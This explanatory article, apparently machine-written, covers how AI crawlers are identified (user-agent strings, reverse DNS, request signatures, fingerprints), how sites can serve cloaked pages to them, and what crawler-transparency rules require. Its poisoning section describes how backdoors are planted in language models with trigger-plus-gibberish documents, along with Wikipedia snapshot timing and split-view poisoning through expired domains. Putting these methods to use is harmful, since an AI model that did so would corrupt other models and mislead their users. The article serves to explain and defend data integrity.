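# Crawler identity and the integrity of web data gathered for training AI

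## How web pages become AI training data, and where a site can interfere

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Much of that text comes from the public web. Companies and nonprofits gather it with crawlers, programs that automatically request web pages and store what they receive. Similar programs fetch pages live when someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude a question. In both cases, the model works from the copy the program received. A site's operator can often distinguish such a program from a person's browser, and can then block it or send it a page that no human visitor sees.

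### From request to response

A web page is a response that a server composes when a browser or crawler requests an address. The request includes a few lines about the sender. One of these is the User-Agent string, which names the software, though any sender can write anything in it. The string that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives its crawler GPTBot contains that name, a version number and a link to an explanation.

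The server returns a status code and usually a page. Code 200 means the request succeeded, and 403 means the server refused it. The server often belongs to a content delivery network (CDN), an intermediary such as Cloudflare that answers requests on behalf of many sites. The web's design allows a server to send different content to different visitors, and servers often do so for ordinary reasons such as language, location and advertising.

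A site can also use a file called robots.txt to state in advance which crawlers may fetch which pages. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an honor system, since nothing forces crawlers to follow the file.

### Three kinds of AI crawler

AI companies run several crawlers, under different names, for different uses of the pages. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which Cloudflare's *Bot reference* labels AI Crawler, AI Search and AI Assistant. The crawler names below come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

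| Kind | OpenAI | Anthropic | Purpose of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Text for training future models |
| AI search crawler | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Better results in the assistant's search feature |
| On-demand fetcher | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Material for answering one user's question |

A site can set separate rules for each crawler name. According to Anthropic, restricting ClaudeBot signals that a site's future material should be left out of training data, while disabling Claude-User keeps the site's pages out of answers to users' questions. Since October 30, 2026, Anthropic has also honored a general "no AI training" signal, though any rule that names ClaudeBot overrides it. Some companies apply robots.txt less strictly to on-demand fetchers. OpenAI warns that the file's rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates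 its requests.

The three overlap somewhat. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search. Liu and colleagues add that a page fetched for an assistant could reach training data if the company later trains on its conversation logs. They also point out that a site owner cannot verify what a company does with pages its search crawler collected. So a page that a site altered for one purpose may be used for another.

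### Common Crawl

Many model builders rely on someone else's crawl, alone or alongside their own. The most important supplier is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It publishes a new archive of web pages about once a month. The November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself by name in the User-Agent string and obeys robots.txt. The archive stores each complete server response in WARC records, which do not change once written, and also offers the plain text of the pages.

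So many corpora depend on this archive mostly because crawling billions of pages takes infrastructure that few organizations have, and Common Crawl gives its results away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, traces the project to Elbaz's wish to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only firms like Google had. Common Crawl cites the study's count that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of its data.

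Current practice at the largest companies is harder to establish because several of them publish little about their training data. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts a November 2025 article by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, which reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon had all been able to train on news articles from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl disputes Reisner's article, in particular the charge that it lied to publishers.

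The archive's main crawl engineer told Baack that it covers a very small part of the web, and the crawl favors domains that many others link to. For the pages it does cover, dependence on the archive affects data integrity because a server's single response to CCBot can end up in the training data of many models whose builders never contacted the site.

### From archive to corpus

According to Baack, Common Crawl removes very little from its archive on principle, so that researchers can study even the hate speech in it. Before training, every model builder filters the data or uses a version that someone else has filtered. The sequence of filtering steps is called a curation pipeline.

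*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes in unusual detail how the model's developers turned web pages into training data. They started with 104 Common Crawl archives, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the text from the HTML, the code that lays out a page. Filters based on simple rules then discarded documents with heavy internal repetition or common spam phrases, among other things, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents, with 36.5 trillion bytes of text.

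Existing pipelines differ in their filtering and deduplication but share largely the same core design, according to *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a competing pipeline. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus built from almost 100 archives. Its pipeline dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, extracted the text and sorted it by language with an automatic classifier.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true or whether other visitors received the same one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran deliberately faulty text and code through several public pipelines and concluded that curation keeps documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct. Baack notes that pretraining data is too large for people to review manually.

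Deduplication could discard honest copies of a page, which may sit in earlier archives, and keep an altered one. The *Olmo 3* pipeline kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of matching documents, so if a site began to alter a sentence or two for crawlers, the altered copy could displace the older ones.

Text that survives filtering goes into pretraining, where it helps adjust the model's numerical parameters along with billions of other documents. After that, no label connects what the model has learned to the page it came from. Retrieval skips this months-long pipeline. When a user asks a question, an on-demand fetcher gets the page, and the assistant places its text in the model's context, the material the model reads before it answers. A single altered page can therefore shape the answer directly.

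### One address, two pages

Suppose an online shop sells a kettle. A customer who opens the product page in a browser sees the price, the capacity, and a notice that the manufacturer has recalled one batch because the handle can come loose. When GPTBot requests the same page, the shop's server sends a version that keeps the price and capacity but omits the recall notice and adds a claim that independent testers rate this kettle the safest on the market. The crawler stores that version, and the filters keep it because it is fluent, free of spam and the right length.

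Nobody at the AI company sees the page with the recall notice, because none of the company's programs received it. Even an employee who suspected a problem might not find it. If they opened the address in an ordinary browser, they would see the recall notice where it should be and, without the stored copy to compare, would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

The kettle page for GPTBot is a tailored page, meaning its content depends on who the site thinks is asking. Cloaking is serving such pages to machines while showing people something else. The term comes from web search, and Google defines it more narrowly, as showing visitors and search engines different content in order to rank higher and deceive people.

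Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, point out that users who clicked on a search result could notice cloaking. If a site showed Google's crawler an article about mortgages but showed visitors a casino, anyone who followed the link saw the casino and knew something was wrong. Google still asks users to report such sites, alongside its automated detection and human review. Since May 2026, its spam policies have also expressly covered the AI-written answers in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. But AI companies lack this help from users, because the AI system reads the page and the person who asked receives only its answer.

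This is slightly too strong for retrieval, because assistants often link to their sources. A careful user could follow the link to the kettle shop and find the recall notice that the answer left out. She would probably blame the assistant for careless reading, though, since the page she sees looks honest. Answers that come from a model's training usually have no link to follow.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

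Data poisoning means placing content in a model's training data in order to change or degrade the model's behavior, so whether the kettle shop has also done this depends on its aim. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning under both availability violations, which make a system less usable, and integrity violations, which make its output wrong in ways that suit the attacker. If the shop hoped that future models would recommend its product, its conduct falls under integrity.

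A more specialized form of poisoning creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, such as an odd phrase in the user's message. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor created by adding training documents that each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The resulting models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. As few as 250 such documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor because testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to type it.

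Poisoning is a purpose and cloaking is a delivery method, and either can occur without the other. A publisher that shows on-demand fetchers a paid advertisement is cloaking, but it may not intend to affect training data. An attacker can also poison a corpus through a page that everyone can read.

### Refusal, tailoring and open falsehood

A site can refuse a crawler by returning a 403 code, a demand for payment or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors) instead of the page. The site has to recognize a particular crawler to refuse it, but it can do so without deception, and the crawler's operator can count the refusals in its logs. Refusals leave gaps in the corpus, which can distort what a model learns. Baack mentions Facebook and the *New York Times* among the domains that block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages. A builder who knows that a newspaper is missing can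 license its articles or look elsewhere, but one who holds a false copy does not know that it needs replacing.

Altering a page is harder to notice than denying access to it. In the classification by Chen and colleagues, a site may cut part of the text, substitute a different page or add material, including instructions addressed to the model. Of the forms of different treatment they list, the AI system receiving the response can detect only denial, because an altered page looks like any other successful response.

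A site may send crawlers different content without hostile intent. Some sites build their pages with scripts that many crawlers do not run, so they send those crawlers a ready-made version, without which the crawlers would receive no text. Others send fake content to defend against unwanted crawling. Liu and colleagues give Cloudflare's Labyrinth as an example.

Misleading text shown to every visitor can enter training data without anyone having to recognize the crawler or prepare a separate version for it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles, which are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert a falsehood just before a given article is copied. Volunteers typically revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the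 false text, which anyone who opened the article before the revert would also have seen.

Some image datasets consist only of a list of addresses, and whoever uses the dataset downloads the images later. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's curator saw one thing and the later downloader gets another. It resembles cloaking, but the content differs because of the date of the visit, and the attacker can serve the new images to every visitor.

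A tailored page used to mislead is the only one of these methods that requires a site to both recognize a crawler and deceive it. If the kettle shop could not tell GPTBot from a customer's browser, GPTBot would get the recall notice. Disguising the crawler would not help against the false Wikipedia edit, because every visitor gets the same page. Most text aimed at AI systems also seems to be served to every visitor. Of 77 sites where Chen and colleagues detected wording typical of such text, 76 served the same words to browsers.

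## How websites recognize AI crawlers

The kettle shop can hide the recall notice from GPTBot only if it can tell GPTBot from a customer, usually before it sends the page. Chen and colleagues group the evidence into four classes: the name a visitor declares, the network address it connects from, technical traces of the software it runs, and its behavior over time. Commercial bot-detection services weigh all four. A cryptographic signature on each request is a newer form of evidence and is still in early use.

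A company that wants sites to recognize its crawler can supply a name, a list of IP addresses or a cryptographic signature. Sites can observe a crawler's behavior and the traces its software leaves without the company's help, so this evidence matters most when a crawler poses as an ordinary browser.

### The declared name

The simplest check is to look for a known crawler name in the User-Agent string. In the string that OpenAI gives for OAI-SearchBot, most of the text describes Chrome 131 on a Mac, and the crawler's name comes near the end. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard for signing requests, explains that a crawler built on Chrome's engine may have to look like Chrome for pages to render properly, while its owner still wants sites to tell it apart. A site that compared the whole string, not just the name, would have missed the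 newer version of GPTBot when its version number rose from 1.3 to 1.4 between May and July 2026.

A declared name does not prove a crawler's identity, because any program can send it. Common Crawl warns on *CCBot*, its page for site owners, that other crawlers falsely use its crawler's name. They may do this to get the access that sites grant to well-known crawlers. A company can also disguise its crawler by sending an ordinary browser's user-agent string instead of the crawler's name.

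A site that wants to tailor pages to crawlers may not need to verify their names. If the kettle shop sends its altered page to every visitor that claims to be GPTBot, a few impostors will receive it too, but this does the shop almost no harm. Verification matters more to a site that gives crawlers something valuable, such as articles behind a paywall. It would also help a dishonest site avoid investigators, because a researcher who used GPTBot's name would fail the check and could receive the ordinary page.

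### Checking the address

Every request arrives from an IP address, a number that tells the server where to send its response. A sender can fake this address, but the response then goes to the fake address and the sender never gets the page. Convincingly impersonating a crawler therefore requires control of a machine or network at one of the crawler's own addresses.

The site still has to know which addresses belong to the crawler. The crawler's owner can publish a list of them or use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. An ordinary, or forward, DNS lookup finds the address for a given name, while a reverse lookup finds the name for a given address.

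Suppose the kettle shop finds a request in its log that claims to come from Googlebot, Google's search crawler, and the request came from 66.249.66.1. Google recommends this procedure:

1. Run a reverse lookup on 66.249.66.1. It returns the name crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. Check that the name belongs to one of Google's domains. This one ends in googlebot.com.
3. Run a forward lookup on that name. It returns 66.249.66.1.
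4. Compare the result with the address in the log. They match, so the request is genuine.

The check needs the forward lookup because whoever controls a block of addresses also controls what a reverse lookup on them returns. An impostor at 203.0.113.7 could set the reverse record for that address to Googlebot's name and pass the first two steps. But only Google controls the forward records for googlebot.com. The forward lookup would return 66.249.66.1, which is not the address in the log, so the shop would know that the claim was false.

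Google lists three acceptable domains, but they do not all identify the same kind of request. Its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, have names under googlebot.com. Some names under googleusercontent.com belong to fetches that other people trigger, for example when a website hosted on Google's cloud retrieves a news feed for one of its users. Such a name shows that the request came from Google's machines, but not that Google chose to fetch the page. A site that wants to confirm that a visitor is Googlebot should look for a name under googlebot.com.

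Manual lookups suit a single suspicious request. For larger volumes, Google publishes files of address ranges that a site can check requests against automatically. A CDN can also check crawlers for its customers. Cloudflare either downloads the address list that a crawler's owner publishes or collects the addresses that send requests under the crawler's name. For collected addresses, it runs reverse lookups and keeps those that resolve to the owner's domain. The kettle shop may never run a lookup itself, because its CDN has already separated verified crawlers from the rest.

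This proof takes the crawler's owner more money and effort than giving a name does. Cloudflare accepts the list method only for crawlers with a fixed and limited set of addresses. Meunier and Major describe buying dedicated blocks as expensive, slow and dependent on specialist knowledge, and a block may have a bad reputation from previous use. Renting machines from a cloud provider avoids the purchase but makes ownership less clear. The provider includes the addresses in its own published ranges, the crawler's operator then publishes them again, and little ties that second list to the company renting the machines.

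Fixed addresses also make a crawler easy to identify. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed CCBot's address ranges as of November 2024, and three of the blocks contained only 20 addresses in total. A site configured with the published ranges can recognize the crawler even if its User-Agent name changes.

Chen and colleagues tested whether sites treat a crawler differently when its network address matches its name. They first sent requests under the name Claude-User from their own network, and many sites refused them. They then used Claude's page-fetching tool to have Anthropic's real fetcher request 326 pages, including 180 where sites had refused the imitation. The real fetcher received 77% of those 180 pages. It declined to fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked it on only 2%. Its software also differed from the researchers', so the address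 may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the idea that many sites or their CDNs check whether a crawler's address matches its name.

The same experiment shows a limit of address checks. Outsiders cannot send requests from Anthropic's addresses, but any Claude user can ask the fetcher to visit a page. Verifying an on-demand fetcher's address therefore identifies the company that sent the request, but not who wanted the page or why. Outsiders cannot direct a training crawler in this way, since its operator chooses what it collects.

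### What the companies publish

How much a site can learn from a crawler's name and address depends on what the crawler's owner documents. The table compares four organizations' crawler pages as of 2026.

| Organization | Crawlers named on the page | Address lists | Reverse DNS check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User, OAI-AdsBot | One file for each crawler | None described |
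| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot, Claude-User | One list | None described |
| Google | Googlebot and others, in three categories | Five files, split by category | Yes, with a name pattern for each category |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | One file | Yes, though not for the newer IPv6 addresses listed in 2024 |

OpenAI publishes separate address files for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, so a site can distinguish them by address, provided the files do not overlap. With Anthropic, the address identifies only the company, so a site relies on the User-Agent string to distinguish requests for training from those prompted by a user's question. Anthropic also advises site owners against blocking its crawlers by address, which may stop a crawler from reading the owner's instructions in robots.txt.

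OpenAI's fourth crawler, OAI-AdsBot, visits only pages that advertisers submit for ads in ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not use the data this crawler collects to train foundation models. Anthropic uses the name Claude-Agent for the browsers it hosts for Claude's longer tasks, and describes them on a separate page.

A site cannot recognize Google's training crawls by looking for the name Google-Extended, because no request arrives under that name. A site can list Google-Extended in robots.txt to limit some uses of its pages by Google's generative models, but Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that it is only a control setting and does not change what Googlebot crawls. A site that altered the pages it sends to Googlebot to mislead Google's models would also alter what Google Search receives and risk a penalty for cloaking.

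Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, documents PerplexityBot for search and Perplexity-User for users' requests, according to Mehri and colleagues. In a help article available in August 2025, Perplexity said it did not build foundation models, so the pages PerplexityBot collected would not be used for pretraining. It added that if robots.txt blocked a page, it might still index the domain, the headline and a brief factual summary. Mehri and colleagues found no documentation from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for its crawler Bytespider.

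### Signing a request

A signature lets a crawler prove a connection to a domain without depending on the address it uses. A draft by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google describes this method, called Web Bot Auth. The draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The group's version 00 is dated September 1, 2026 and expires on March 5, 2027, as drafts do after six months.

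The method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The crawler's operator keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and publishes the public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If a crawler run from the domain crawler.example visits the kettle shop, the exchange works as follows:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a small file at a reserved location on crawler.example. The file gives each key an identifier calculated from the key itself.
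2. The crawler prepares its request and adds a header, an extra line of information, named Signature-Agent. This header contains the web address where the shop can find the keys.
3. The crawler lists the covered components, the parts of the request that the signature will protect. They must include the Signature-Agent entry and either the shop's host name or the full address of the page. The crawler also states when it created the signature, when the signature expires, which key it used, and a tag that marks the purpose as Web Bot Auth.
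4. The crawler uses the private key to compute a signature over all of this, and sends the request.
5. The shop, or its CDN, reads the headers and finds the matching public key. If it has no recent copy of the directory, it fetches one. It then checks the signature against the covered components and confirms that the signature has not expired.

If someone changes a covered component in transit, the check fails. The shop's host name is one of these components, so a signature copied from a request to the shop won't work at a bank.

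Someone who sees a signed request could still reuse it at the same site. A signature that covers only the host name is valid for any page there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and they suggest that crawlers also cover the page's path and the request method to limit how a copied signature can be used. A site can also ask for a one-time value in each signature, but it then has to keep track of the values it has received.

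The shop also has to remember which directory each key came from. Suppose it stored all keys in one pool, and an attacker published a key at attacker.example. After one honest request from that address, the key would be in the pool. The attacker could then sign a new request with the same key but name crawler.example in the Signature-Agent header. The shop would find the key in its pool, verify the signature and credit the request to crawler.example. The operator of crawler.example could not detect this, since the shop would never consult its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the directory's address and the key together.

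A site may be unable to check a request's signature, for instance when the key directory is offline. Meunier and Major call such a request unverified and advise sites to keep it separate from one whose signature is wrong. A site may still use address checks in these cases, but it should not treat the unchecked signature as proof of identity.

Signing lets a small operator move between cloud providers without losing its identity, and it needs no dedicated addresses. However, it requires safe storage of the private key and some computing time for every request. If someone steals the key, the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies, because the draft has no faster way to revoke it.

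### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from a particular directory signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the crawler, whether the crawler is benign, or whether the site has authorized its request. A spammer can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then register another domain if sites block the first. The design assumes that operators are honest and want sites to recognize them from one visit to the next, and each site still has to decide which operators to trust.

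The draft does not cover anonymous authentication, which might let a crawler prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. This could give a site less information with which to tailor a page. Meunier and Major instead assume a publicly discoverable identity, and tell operators who do not want to identify themselves to use something else. They also caution against reading anything into a missing signature, since most requests, whether from people or programs, are unsigned.

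The signature covers the crawler's request but doesn't constrain the site's response. The kettle shop could verify a signed request and still send the page without the recall notice. Meunier and Major list giving bots different content among the uses for which the directory's address is a sufficient identifier. Sites can do this for innocent reasons, as when they prepare ready-made pages for crawlers, but the signature gives a dishonest site the same certainty about who is making the request.

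Most of the known signers are programs that browse on a user's behalf. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison logged a signed request from ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser, and traced the signing key to a directory on chatgpt.com. The request's Signature-Agent header used an older format, which the 2026 draft still allows sites to accept but no longer allows crawlers to send.

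Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, from June 2026, describes a trial in which the company signs some requests from its Google-Agent. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent strings as well. For sites that cannot accept a delay, it suggests sending the page first, checking the signature afterward, and applying any penalty to the sender's later requests. A site that does this cannot use the signature to choose which version of the page to send in response to that first request.

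Amazon signs every request from AgentCore Browser, its hosted browser for AI agents, according to *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, an Amazon announcement reposted by HKU SPACE. Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security can check those signatures and let the agent skip a CAPTCHA if the site's owner permits verified bots. Cloudflare also signs requests from its own hosted browser, Browser Run. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists signatures among the ways the company authenticates verified bots.

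OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl describe IP address checks on their crawler pages but do not mention signatures. Based on this documentation, a site still has to use the IP address to confirm that a visitor is GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot.

### Traces of the software

If a crawler declares no name, uses an unlisted address and sends no signature, a site can still try to identify its software. Most web connections begin by negotiating encryption under a protocol called TLS. The visitor's program first lists the encryption methods and other options it supports. Browsers and simple download scripts usually send different lists, so the server can form a fingerprint of the software before it reads the page request. If the User-Agent string then names Chrome but the list is typical of a download script, the string is probably false.

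A TLS fingerprint identifies a kind of software but is weak evidence of who runs it. A capable operator can also copy one, as Chen and colleagues did in their measurements with a simple download program that reproduced Chrome's TLS settings. Copying takes some engineering, and the operator may have to repeat the work when Chrome changes.

A site can also test whether a visitor runs scripts, which is harder to fake. It sends a small JavaScript program and withholds the page until it gets the right result. A browser runs the program automatically, but the major AI companies' crawlers do not execute JavaScript, according to Chen and colleagues. An operator can pass the test by using a real browser, but that takes more computing power per page, which adds up over billions of pages. Failing the test does not prove that the visitor is an AI crawler, because a search crawler or a person who has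 turned scripts off would also fail.

Chen and colleagues tested how sites react to these traces by comparing several clients with a full Chrome browser on 1,028 popular sites. When their download program declared itself to be Chrome and matched Chrome's TLS settings, 10.4% of the sites that served the real browser still refused it. They also tested Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, in a mode that displays no window. It could run scripts, but 12.9% of the sites refused it. Some sites evidently check finer details than TLS settings and script execution.

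The declared name affected refusals more than the software or the network did. When a full browser changed only its User-Agent string to say ChatGPT-User, 19.3% of the sites refused it. Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effects. Declaring an AI crawler's name raised the probability of refusal by 8.3 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the name. Using the download program raised it by 3.3 points and the windowless browser by 4.4, while connecting from a home line instead of a university network lowered it by 3.3. They did not model altered pages this way, because a page's scripts can change its text regardless of who requests it. The figures therefore apply only to refusals, and sites that alter pages may weigh the signals differently.

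### Behavior over time

Some AI agents operate a real browser, so their software looks much like a person's. *FP-Agent* (2026) compares seven of them with human users. Browser fingerprints were of limited help when several agents used the same browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. A detector based on these differences recognized all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection recognized one.

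Training crawlers seldom leave traces such as mouse movements, because they only download pages. A site can instead look at how many pages a visitor requests, how quickly, and in what order. An operator can make the pattern less obvious by slowing the crawler down or spreading requests over many addresses, but this takes time or money. Behavior is also weak evidence on a first visit, because a crawler that requests one page and leaves gives the site almost nothing to analyze.

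A CDN has an advantage in recognizing crawlers because it observes traffic to many sites. In August 2025, Cloudflare attributed an undeclared crawler to Perplexity, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the crawler (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*).

### Undeclared downloaders in server logs

Carlini and colleagues recorded how undeclared collection appears to the server receiving the requests. While studying split-view poisoning, they acquired six expired domains from each of ten image datasets, so anyone downloading one of the datasets would contact their server. They logged requests for a year from August 2022 and received about 15 million a month. They poisoned nothing and answered requests for the images with a "file not found" error.

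Much of this traffic came from search crawlers and other visitors that were not downloading the datasets. The team counted an address as a downloader if it requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on the researchers' six domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. For one dataset, CC-3M, the team had received 51,000 image requests a month from 2,401 addresses. Applying both rules left 28,000 requests from 64 addresses.

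The downloaders did not identify themselves, but 77% of the traffic to the researchers' domains carried the same User-Agent string, that of Firefox 72 on Ubuntu Linux. Carlini and colleagues found the identical string in the code of img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets. That version of Firefox was more than two years old when the logging began, so few people were likely to be using it. The string therefore identified the tool almost as clearly as a declared name would have, though it did not identify who was running it.

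The order of the requests gave stronger evidence. Each dataset listed its image addresses in random order, and most people who downloaded Conceptual 12M, another of the datasets, requested the researchers' images in the order listed. A visitor without the list would have had no reason to follow that order across unrelated domains. Some downloads finished within hours and others took weeks. A few paused and later resumed from a different IP address, but the researchers could still match the two parts by their place in the list.

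A programmer could replace the Firefox string by editing one line of code. Shuffling the list before the download would hide the order, and is also easy for someone who thinks of it. The owner of one small site would probably not have noticed the order anyway, because they would see only a handful of requests from a list of millions. Carlini and colleagues could see it because they held six domains from each dataset and knew the index. A CDN that served many of the listed domains could make the same comparison.

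## The case for crawlers that declare and prove who they are

The people who downloaded images from Carlini and colleagues' domains left no name, only the User-Agent string of an old Firefox browser. A site owner who objected could not have asked them to stop or offered them terms. Supporters of declared crawling think crawler operators should say who they are, and many also want them to prove it.

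Organizations have different reasons for wanting crawlers to prove who they are. Cloudflare, the BBC, Google and OpenAI presented use cases at an IETF session on authenticating bots in July 2025. According to *webbotauth* (2025), a summary of that session, the topics included content licensing, bot protection and crawler policies. A publisher that wants to control its articles, an AI company that wants its crawler admitted and a CDN that sells protection from bots could all use the same proof.

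### Consent

Sites mostly set terms for crawlers by name. A newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results without supplying training data can allow OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot. If an AI company collects the same articles under a Chrome User-Agent string, the newspaper can't refuse unless it recognizes that the visitor is a crawler.

Publishers have taken this complaint to lawmakers. In *First in the Nation Legislation*, the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, said that some AI systems had for years hidden their crawlers' identities to get into newspapers' and broadcasters' services. It added that millions of bot requests a day often overwhelm local outlets. But that count does not show how many of the requests come from AI companies.

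A site can consent to some crawling without knowing who runs the crawler. In *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a discussion draft for the IETF's working group, Nottingham (2026) describes several conditions a site might set, such as admitting or refusing crawlers on a list, admitting only nonprofits, or admitting anyone who pays. Only the first implies that the site knows who is behind the crawler. A site that charges everyone the same price could accept payment without knowing the buyer's identity.

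A crawler's name also identifies only the organization collecting the pages. A newspaper that admits CCBot lets Common Crawl archive its articles, but it cannot use CCBot's name to choose which AI developers may train on them.

### Protection from impostors

Suppose someone floods the kettle shop with requests under ClaudeBot's name. If the shop identifies crawlers by name alone, it blocks ClaudeBot, and Anthropic loses access because of traffic it never sent. Checking an address or a signature would let the shop block the impostor and keep admitting the real crawler. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth* (2025), describes protection against impersonation as something that both sites and crawler operators want.

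When crawlers don't prove who they are, a site that wants to stop abuse usually blocks the IP address it comes from. Nottingham points out that this also blocks everyone else who uses the address, possibly permanently. Anyone blocked by mistake gets no explanation and has little chance to correct the error.

Proof of identity can stop an impostor from passing as ClaudeBot, but the impostor can return claiming to be Chrome, without a signature, and look like most of the web's traffic.

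### Accountability

A stable identity makes it easier for a site to check that a crawler obeys robots.txt and to measure how many requests it makes and when. The site can group the crawler's requests even after the crawler moves to new IP addresses. Nottingham considers this use of identity uncontroversial, unlike its use for access control.

Signatures could also make a site's log more convincing to outsiders. If the crawler and the shop shared one secret key, the shop could produce valid signatures itself, and its log would prove little in a dispute. Meunier and Major prohibit shared keys partly for this reason. Under their method, the shop holds only the public key. If it complains that crawler.example fetched a page that robots.txt disallowed, the operator cannot easily claim that the shop invented the request.

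However, a signature that covers only the host name doesn't prove which page the crawler requested. A dishonest shop could copy the signature from a request for its home page and log it with a request for a forbidden page. Signing the page's path as well would protect the crawler's operator from this.

An operator can still abandon a domain and start again under another, so this kind of accountability works best on companies with a reputation to lose.

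### Access

A crawler that gives its name without proof can lose access. Chen and colleagues found that most refusals disappeared when the same program claimed to be a browser, and they conclude that honest declaration has itself become a reason for refusal. Proof restored much of the lost access in their test, where Anthropic's real fetcher received most of the pages that had been denied to an imitation. They call verifiable identity the foundation of a trustworthy web for AI agents.

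The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers tested a fetcher from a well-known company, but not an obscure crawler with equally good proof of identity. The fetcher also worked on demand, and such fetchers can bring a publisher a citation or a reader. Proof of identity helps a crawler get access mainly to sites that already want it to visit. A publisher that blocks training crawlers can use the same proof to block them more accurately, so a verified GPTBot might gain nothing.

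### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to turn parts of this position into legal duties. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, describe a recent focus on crawler transparency in the United States. The European Union's earlier rules mostly cover what a company publishes about its crawling afterward.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU template for the public summary of training content | Crawler names, purposes and behavior, and the main domains crawled | Binding |
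| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, copyright chapter | Crawlers that follow robots.txt, and public information about them | Voluntary |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of training data | Binding since January 1, 2026 |
| New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act | Identity and purpose, disclosed to news sites by the time of access | Legislature passed it in June 2026; not in force |
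| US Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Identity and purpose, disclosed to any website before access | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. A company that used its own crawlers, or had someone crawl on its behalf, must name the crawlers and state their purposes and the period of collection. It must also describe how they behaved, for example toward robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and paywalls, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

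Common Crawl's archives fall under a separate heading for public datasets, where the company names and links to the large datasets without describing any crawler. The mandatory parts also leave out pages that an assistant retrieves to answer a question, unless the model is trained on them.

The template is compulsory, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

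A publisher can learn from the summary that a crawler took its pages, but only after the model is released. The template does not require a crawler to identify itself to the site during the visit. A company that crawled under a browser's name could apparently comply by describing that crawler truthfully afterward.

The Code of Practice comes closer to regulating how crawlers visit sites. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and not to bypass paywalls or similar barriers. They also agree to publish information about their crawlers and to offer copyright holders automatic notice of changes. The chapter does not require them to prove a crawler's identity with an address list or a signature.

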